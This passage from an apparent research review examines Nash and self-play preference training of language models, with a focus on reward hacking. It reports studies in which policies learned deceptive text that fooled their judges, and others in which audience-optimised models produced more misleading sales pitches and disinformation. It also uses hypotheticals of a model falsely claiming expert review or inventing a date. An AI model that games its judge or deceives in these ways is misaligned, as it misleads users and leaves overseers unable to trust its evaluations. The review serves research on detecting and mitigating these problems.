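All three methods raised the average score, and the differences between them are small except on IFEval and TruthfulQA, where INPO leads. Zhang and colleagues suggest that preference training helps a model use abilities it already has, so the rise in the mathematics score doesn't mean that the models learned new mathematics.

Of these tests, TruthfulQA comes closest to measuring factual accuracy. INPO's score on it rose by 11.5 points, compared with 7.3 for iterative DPO. But the test only checks whether a model repeats popular misconceptions, so it is weak evidence of how often the model invents a date or a citation in a long answer.

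The COMAL experiments show a larger difference between methods. Llama 3 8B Instruct had already had extensive preference training, and one more pass of DPO cut its score on BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult reasoning tasks, from 66.4 to 51.0. Its score on the programming test HumanEval fell from 79.2 to 65.6. Training with COMAL instead lowered the scores only to 63.3 and 77.2.

COMAL's preservation of the model's abilities seems to come from refreshing the responses during training rather than from the equilibrium. Iterative IPO and INPO preserved those abilities about as well as COMAL did, but one-pass IPO, which uses the same loss as iterative IPO, did almost as badly as DPO, with 53.4 and 65.3. There was no such damage with Qwen, where every method raised the GSM8K score from 77.5 to about 91 and DPO scored slightly higher than COMAL on HumanEval.

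Tsai and colleagues did not test other abilities, and they list testing them among the most important additions to their study. The Stackelberg Follower's lower IFEval score showed that gains in preference don't guarantee gains in other abilities.

### No human ratings

None of these four studies reports human ratings of its trained models' outputs. Munos and colleagues call human preferences the ideal test and use PaLM 2 as a substitute. Tsai and colleagues acknowledge that both their training signal and their evaluation come from a language model's judgments.

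The early work on RLHF, including the comparison of InstructGPT with GPT-3, relied on human labelers. The results for the game methods show that other language models prefer their responses. These studies did not test whether people would prefer those responses to the outputs of an equally well-tuned reward-model method.

A test with human judges could be fairly small. If people preferred one model's responses 55% of the time, about 800 independent comparisons would detect the difference in four out of five studies, at the usual 5% significance level. That is roughly one comparison for each prompt in AlpacaEval. Testing whether the game works better for a population with divided preferences would take more comparisons, because several people would have to judge the same responses, and researchers would have to record who preferred which.

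## How training against a judge goes wrong

A policy trained in the game learns whatever wins comparisons, and sometimes a response wins because the judge is wrong. The same problem in RLHF is called reward hacking, where the policy finds responses that score well without being good. *Multi-Reward Hacking* (2026) formally defines a proxy reward as hackable if some policy does better than another on the proxy but worse on the true reward. The definition also fits a preference judge if we replace "reward" with "win rate".

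Optimising preferences directly can still lead to reward hacking. Munos and colleagues suggest in their review of earlier work that it has "the potential to avoid reward hacking", but they give no experiment to support this. Suppose a model occasionally claims, falsely, that an expert has checked its answer. The judge gives answers with this claim a 90% chance of beating answers without it, though people would prefer the answers without it 80% of the time. Without a KL penalty, the model always makes the claim at equilibrium, because the judge favours answers with the claim over all others. A reward model that gives the claim 2.2 extra points also predicts a 90% chance of winning and has the same solution.

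### Why comparisons might still help

The cap on win rates may limit reward hacking. *A Unified Pairwise Framework for RLHF* (2025) describes a method that trains a policy to beat a known good answer to each prompt. Once a response clearly wins, making it more extreme adds little to its win rate.

Experiments with image generation support this argument. *Pref-GRPO* (2025) compares models trained directly on a reward model's scores with models trained on win rates, which were calculated from the same scores by comparing every pair of images in a group. Training directly on the scores made the images drift towards a dark style, and using win rates greatly reduced the drift. Both methods used the same reward model, so a better judge can't explain the improvement.

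A win rate depends only on which image scores higher, so once an image is dark enough to win, making it darker does not raise its win rate further. But the reward model still ranks the images. If it scores darker ones slightly higher, the darkest of several otherwise equal images still wins, and the next group may start out darker. Comparisons can therefore slow the drift towards darker images, but they don't remove the bias that causes it.

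### Pairwise judges under heavy training

In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) come closest to testing scores against comparisons for text. They treated a large open model, gpt-oss-120b, as the gold standard and trained smaller judges to reproduce its verdicts. They then trained policies against the smaller judges, for up to 1,200 steps in the main experiments, and had gpt-oss-120b evaluate the results. A policy is exploiting errors in its judge if its results improve according to that judge but worsen according to the gold standard.

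In the main experiments, each judge scored one response at a time, from 0 to 9. Most policies eventually received almost perfect scores from their own judge. When the judge scored without reasoning first, every policy eventually did badly by the gold standard. Judges ranged from 1.7 to 14 billion parameters, and using a larger one generally only delayed the decline.

Liu and colleagues repeated the test with a judge that compared two responses. Each response's reward was the share of the policy's other responses to the same prompt that it beat, which is essentially the reward in self-play. The judge agreed with the gold standard on 90% of test pairs, but the policy still learned to exploit it. The pairwise test took about six times as long to run and covered only one policy and one size of judge. It shows that comparisons don't prevent exploitation, but not whether they slow it.

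Policies trained against judges that wrote out their reasoning before deciding kept improving by the gold standard, but when Liu and colleagues read the outputs, they found text written to mislead a judge rather than help a user. An eight-billion-parameter policy trained against a pairwise reasoning judge scored 90.8% on creative writing and 86.2% on difficult prompts in a newer version of Arena-Hard, compared with 92.4% and 86.8% for OpenAI's much stronger o3. The benchmark's judge, GPT-4.1, had taken no part in the training. In the tests where judges gave scores, the gold-standard judge failed to detect the deceptive pattern even when given instructions aimed at it.

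A judge's accuracy on a fixed test set does little to predict whether training against it will go wrong. In the scoring experiments, a 14-billion-parameter judge that used a rubric but did not reason scored 89.7 for agreement with the gold standard, where 100 is perfect, and an eight-billion-parameter reasoning judge scored 89.3. Policies trained against the non-reasoning judge did badly by the gold standard, while those trained against the reasoning judge did very well, though partly through deception. Training searches for unusual responses that the judge gets wrong, and a test set of ordinary responses doesn't include these.

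*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) notes that performance can also rise and then fall when a policy learns directly from preference data, without a separate judge or reward model. *RePO* (2025), which describes a relative of DPO, reports that two models' win rates rose when the method filtered out a moderate amount of its training data and fell when it filtered heavily, though heavy filtering also leaves less data to learn from.

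### What the KL penalty prevents

A KL penalty limits how far the policy can move towards a trick that fools the judge. Suppose the reference policy makes the false claim of expert review once in a million responses, and the judge gives it a 90% chance of beating an ordinary response. The two-response formula from earlier gives its frequency at equilibrium:

| Penalty strength $\tau$ | Share of responses with the false claim |
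|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.005% |
| 0.05 | 0.3% |
| 0.03 | 38% |
| 0.02 | 99.8% |

The same figures apply to an excellent but rare response that deserves to win 90% of the time. The penalty depends only on how unusual a response is, so any setting that suppresses the trick also suppresses the excellent response.

Because win rates are capped, the game has an advantage over RLHF here, provided the penalty is strong. If the judge favours the claim 99.9% of the time, a model trained with the game at $\tau = 0.1$ makes the claim in only 0.015% of responses. A model trained with RLHF at the comparable penalty, $\beta = 0.4$, makes it in 97%, because the claim's score is so high. With a weak penalty, models trained with either method make it in almost every response.

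In *RSPO*, Tang, Yoon and colleagues (2025) tested the penalty in self-play on Mistral 7B, with the small pairwise model PairRM as judge. They trained SPPO, which has no penalty for moving away from the starting model, for nine rounds. Its length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 peaked at 29.2% after the third round and then declined. Adding two forms of KL penalty lowered the first-round score from 24.8% to 23.2% but raised the third-round score to 35.4% and made the responses more varied. The improvement over SPPO was smaller with two other models, at 4.9 and 1.3 points.

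Tang and colleagues suspect that SPPO declined because it over-optimised against PairRM, but they didn't establish the cause. Self-play without a penalty can also cycle, even if the judge makes no errors. Tang and colleagues tuned the penalties for each model but ran SPPO with its default settings, so part of the difference may come from tuning.

Other evidence for the KL penalty is weaker. Removing it from INPO lowered results by only one or two points in the experiments described earlier. In Liu and colleagues' study, a KL penalty did not stop policies from exploiting judges that scored responses without reasoning. A penalty of the right strength can probably help, but developers can't find that strength by measuring win rates with the training judge, because a policy can also raise those win rates by exploiting the judge's errors.

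### Winning is relative

Even a judge that predicted people's preferences perfectly would not guarantee good responses. Cai and colleagues make this explicit by defining an aligned policy as one that no rival dominates, rather than one that maximises some underlying utility. If a model can produce only three derivations of a formula, all wrong, the game's solution is the most convincing one or a mixture of them. That solution still meets the definition, because no rival limited to the same three derivations can beat it more than half the time.

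Self-play win rates don't reveal the problem. A policy wins half its comparisons against itself whether its responses are excellent or useless, so Liu and colleagues had to compare their pairwise policies with a fixed model, GPT-4o, to track progress. Reward models have the same limitation. Only the differences between their scores matter, so a high score means a response is better than the alternatives, which may all be poor.

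People may also prefer a false response because they can't check it. Suppose a user asks when a minor treaty was signed, and the two possible responses are an invented date and "I don't know." If 60% of raters prefer the date, always giving it is both the equilibrium without a penalty and the reward maximum. The judge would already match the raters' preferences exactly, so more comparisons of the same kind wouldn't help.

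If developers ask raters only which answer is more helpful, a detailed answer to a dangerous request can beat a refusal. The safety game described earlier avoids this by rewarding the Defender for deflecting harmful requests.

### Competing for an audience

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) show how this can affect training. They trained Qwen3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B to write sales pitches from product descriptions, election statements from candidates' biographies, and social media posts from news articles. GPT-4o-mini played 20 audience members with different personalities, who read two messages and chose one. They saw only the messages, so they could not check claims against the source texts.

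The study used two training methods. Rejection fine-tuning has the model write several messages, then trains it to imitate the one most of the audience prefers. Text feedback does the same and also trains the model to predict what audience members thought of the messages.

El and Zou summarise the results as a 6.3% increase in sales with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, and a 4.9% gain in vote share with 22.3% more disinformation. These pairs need care, because each combines figures from different training runs. The first number in each pair is also the trained model's lead over an even split in choices against the untrained model, in percentage points, while the second is a relative increase from a low starting rate. Matching each gain with the harm from the same run gives a clearer picture:

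| Task | Model and training | Win rate against untrained model | Misleading or false messages, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Llama, rejection fine-tuning | 56.3% | 2.28% → 2.41% |
| Sales | Llama, text feedback | 55.9% | 2.28% → 2.60% |
| Elections | Qwen, rejection fine-tuning | 52.4% | 5.70% → 6.97% |
| Elections | Llama, text feedback | 54.9% | 5.08% → 6.41% |
| Social media | Qwen, text feedback | 57.5% | 1.66% → 4.79% |
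| Social media | Llama, text feedback | 52.4% | 7.78% → 5.53% |

If each of the 1,024 test products got one pitch, the 14% rise in misleading sales pitches would be from about 23 to 27, which could easily be chance. The rise in Qwen's social media disinformation, from about 17 posts to 49, is much too large to be chance. Harmful content increased in nine of the ten combinations of model and type of harm, the exception being Llama's social media posts, which became more accurate.

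One pitch falsely claimed that a watch case was made of silicone, which the product description didn't mention. Such a claim can attract buyers, and the audience has no information showing that it's false. El and Zou also asked people to compare Llama's sales pitches before and after training with text feedback. People chose the trained model's pitch in 520 of 925 comparisons, or 56.2%. Since fewer than 3% of its pitches were misleading, most of this improvement must have come from something other than false claims.

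Neither training method is a Nash method. The models did not train against an opponent that adapted to them, and the procedure did not search for an equilibrium, so the size of these effects doesn't carry over to NLHF. But self-play also compares a model's own responses and makes the winners more likely, so it would reinforce an invented detail that helped a response win. A reward model trained on the same audience's choices would also learn to score such details highly.

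A KL penalty might have reduced the harm. El and Zou cite work on other kinds of harmful fine-tuning in which the penalty did reduce harm but also lowered performance.

### When the model and judge share blind spots

The problem can be harder to notice when the policy and the judge come from similar models or were trained on similar data. If both have learned the same false claim, the policy may never produce a correct alternative, and the judge wouldn't favour it if it did. *Your Self-Play Algorithm is Secretly an Adversarial Imitator* (2026) interprets SPPO as training the policy to imitate the judge's preferences. On that reading, training doesn't correct errors that the judge favours.

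The effect of even a slight bias in the judge can accumulate over training. Suppose the judge prefers responses with a fault over responses without it 52% of the time. Exact self-play with no penalty and a step size of $\eta = 4$ raises the odds of the fault by 8% each round, and by a factor of almost 3,000 over 100 rounds. A KL penalty of $\tau = 0.1$ limits the total rise to 22%. The penalty therefore limits the effect of small biases well, even when it can't stop the model from learning a trick that nearly always wins.

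Developers may miss the drift if they evaluate the model with the same judge or a related one. Tsai and colleagues note that in the original DNO work's largest run, GPT-4 Turbo annotated the training data, supplied the model answers and served as the benchmark opponent. This overlap makes any errors the student learned from GPT-4 Turbo harder to detect, though it doesn't prove that the student learned any.

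Direct measurements of this drift over many rounds are hard to find. The closest evidence comes from Liu and colleagues, who trained some reasoning judges to imitate the gold-standard model's reasoning as well as its verdicts. Policies trained against these judges learned deceptive responses that also fooled the gold standard. When the judges learned only from the verdicts, the policies fooled their own judge but not the gold standard. Imitating the reasoning may have passed on some of the gold standard's weaknesses to the judges. The policies also fooled GPT-4.1, which may share some of these weaknesses because it comes from the same developer as the gold standard.

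Reward-model methods have the same problem whenever language models supply the preferences. Self-play may make it worse because the opponent has the same tendencies as the policy. Adding responses from people or unrelated models would give the judge more alternatives to compare, but the judge would still have to identify the better one.

### Planning for an inaccurate judge

One remedy changes the game so that the policy has to do well even if the judge is somewhat wrong. Ahmed, Ghosh and colleagues, in *Robust Nash Alignment under Preference Uncertainty* (2026), are concerned with what they call "fragile consensus", where a policy relies on majorities so narrow that they may be noise. They replace the single judge with a set $\mathcal{Q}$ of plausible judges and look for

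$$\max_{\pi}\;\min_{\pi'}\;\min_{Q\in\mathcal{Q}}\; Q_\tau(\pi \succ \pi')$$

where $Q_\tau$ is the payoff under judge $Q$ with the usual KL penalties. The opponent in effect chooses both a rival policy and the plausible judge that is worst for $\pi$. The set contains every judge whose total divergence from the learned one, added up over all pairs of responses, is at most $\rho$.

The policy is now guaranteed the highest worst-case payoff that any policy can achieve across the set, which may be lower than the earlier guarantee of a one-half win rate. The new guarantee is useful only if the set includes people's real preferences.

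Ahmed and colleagues first tested the idea on 60 artificial three-response games, each with one narrow majority. With $\rho = 0.2$, the ordinary Nash policy's worst-case payoff was 0.032 below the best possible, while the robust policy's was 0.0014 below. But overly cautious policies, trained for $\rho = 0.4$, did worse on average than the ordinary policy when the judge could vary by only 0.05 or 0.1.

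They then trained a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, using PairRM as the judge. Three other language models compared its summaries with those from Nash-MD. Across two settings of $\rho$ and three judges, the robust version won 57.7% to 73.2% of comparisons in five of the six cases and practically tied in the other, at 49.2%. The result is encouraging because these three judges were not used in training. But the robust version also replaced Nash-MD's mixed opponent with a separately trained one, which could explain some of the gain. Ahmed and colleagues say that none of their experiments verifies the theoretical guarantee.

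The method works better when the judge's preference is close to 50% than when the judge is badly wrong. Changing a preference from 53% to 50% takes a divergence of 0.002, while changing it from 90% to 50% takes 0.51. The summarisation experiments used $\rho = 0.01$ and $0.05$. At those settings, every judge in the plausible set would still favour the false claim of expert review. A larger $\rho$ could cover the error but would make the policy more cautious about everything else. Reward-based methods also have robust versions.

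### More judges, new data and factual checks

Using several judges can help if they make different mistakes, but the benefit depends on how developers combine their scores. If one judge gives a trick a 95% chance of winning and another gives it 30%, the average is 62.5%, so the trick still wins. A rule that requires both judges to favor a response would reject it. *Multi-Reward Hacking* examines how combining reward signals can itself cause drift. Requiring agreement also offers little protection if the judges share a weakness, as with the policies that fooled both gpt-oss-120b and GPT-4.1.

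Developers can also keep one judge out of training and use it only to check progress. In Liu and colleagues' experiments, the gold-standard judge's scores revealed the policies that exploited non-reasoning judges but not the more deceptive ones, which the researchers found only by reading the outputs. Reading a sample of responses takes few resources compared with training and works equally well for reward-model methods.

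New human comparisons can correct a judge if they include responses from the current policy. If people prefer a response with the false claim of expert review only 20% of the time, they would choose it in about four of 20 comparisons, while the judge predicts 18. Even a sample this small would reveal the error. Adversarial Preference Optimization updates its reward model without collecting such comparisons, so people can't reject responses that exploit the model in a new way.

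No controlled test has measured how often developers need fresh human comparisons for Nash training. Fresh comparisons also wouldn't solve the problem of claims that people can't check. For example, a rater who sees only two sales pitches can't tell that the material described in one of them is made up.

Giving the judge more information could help. In El and Zou's study, GPT-4o identified misleading pitches when it could compare them with the product descriptions, which the audience never saw. If the judge had those descriptions during training, it might prefer accurate pitches to misleading ones. The study didn't test this, and the judge could still miss errors that can't be checked against the descriptions.

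When a program can check responses, developers can make every passing response beat every failing one and let the judge decide the rest of the comparisons. The game stays symmetric, so the equilibrium policy still wins at least half the time. Without a KL penalty, the policy also never gives a failing response when a passing one is available, because any passing response would beat the failing one. Reward-model methods can do much the same by subtracting a large amount from a failing response's reward.

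A check catches only the problems it tests for, so code can pass its tests and still contain a security flaw. No program can decide whether a condolence letter is tactful. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026) still uses a preference model as the main reward for open-ended tasks because no program can verify the responses.
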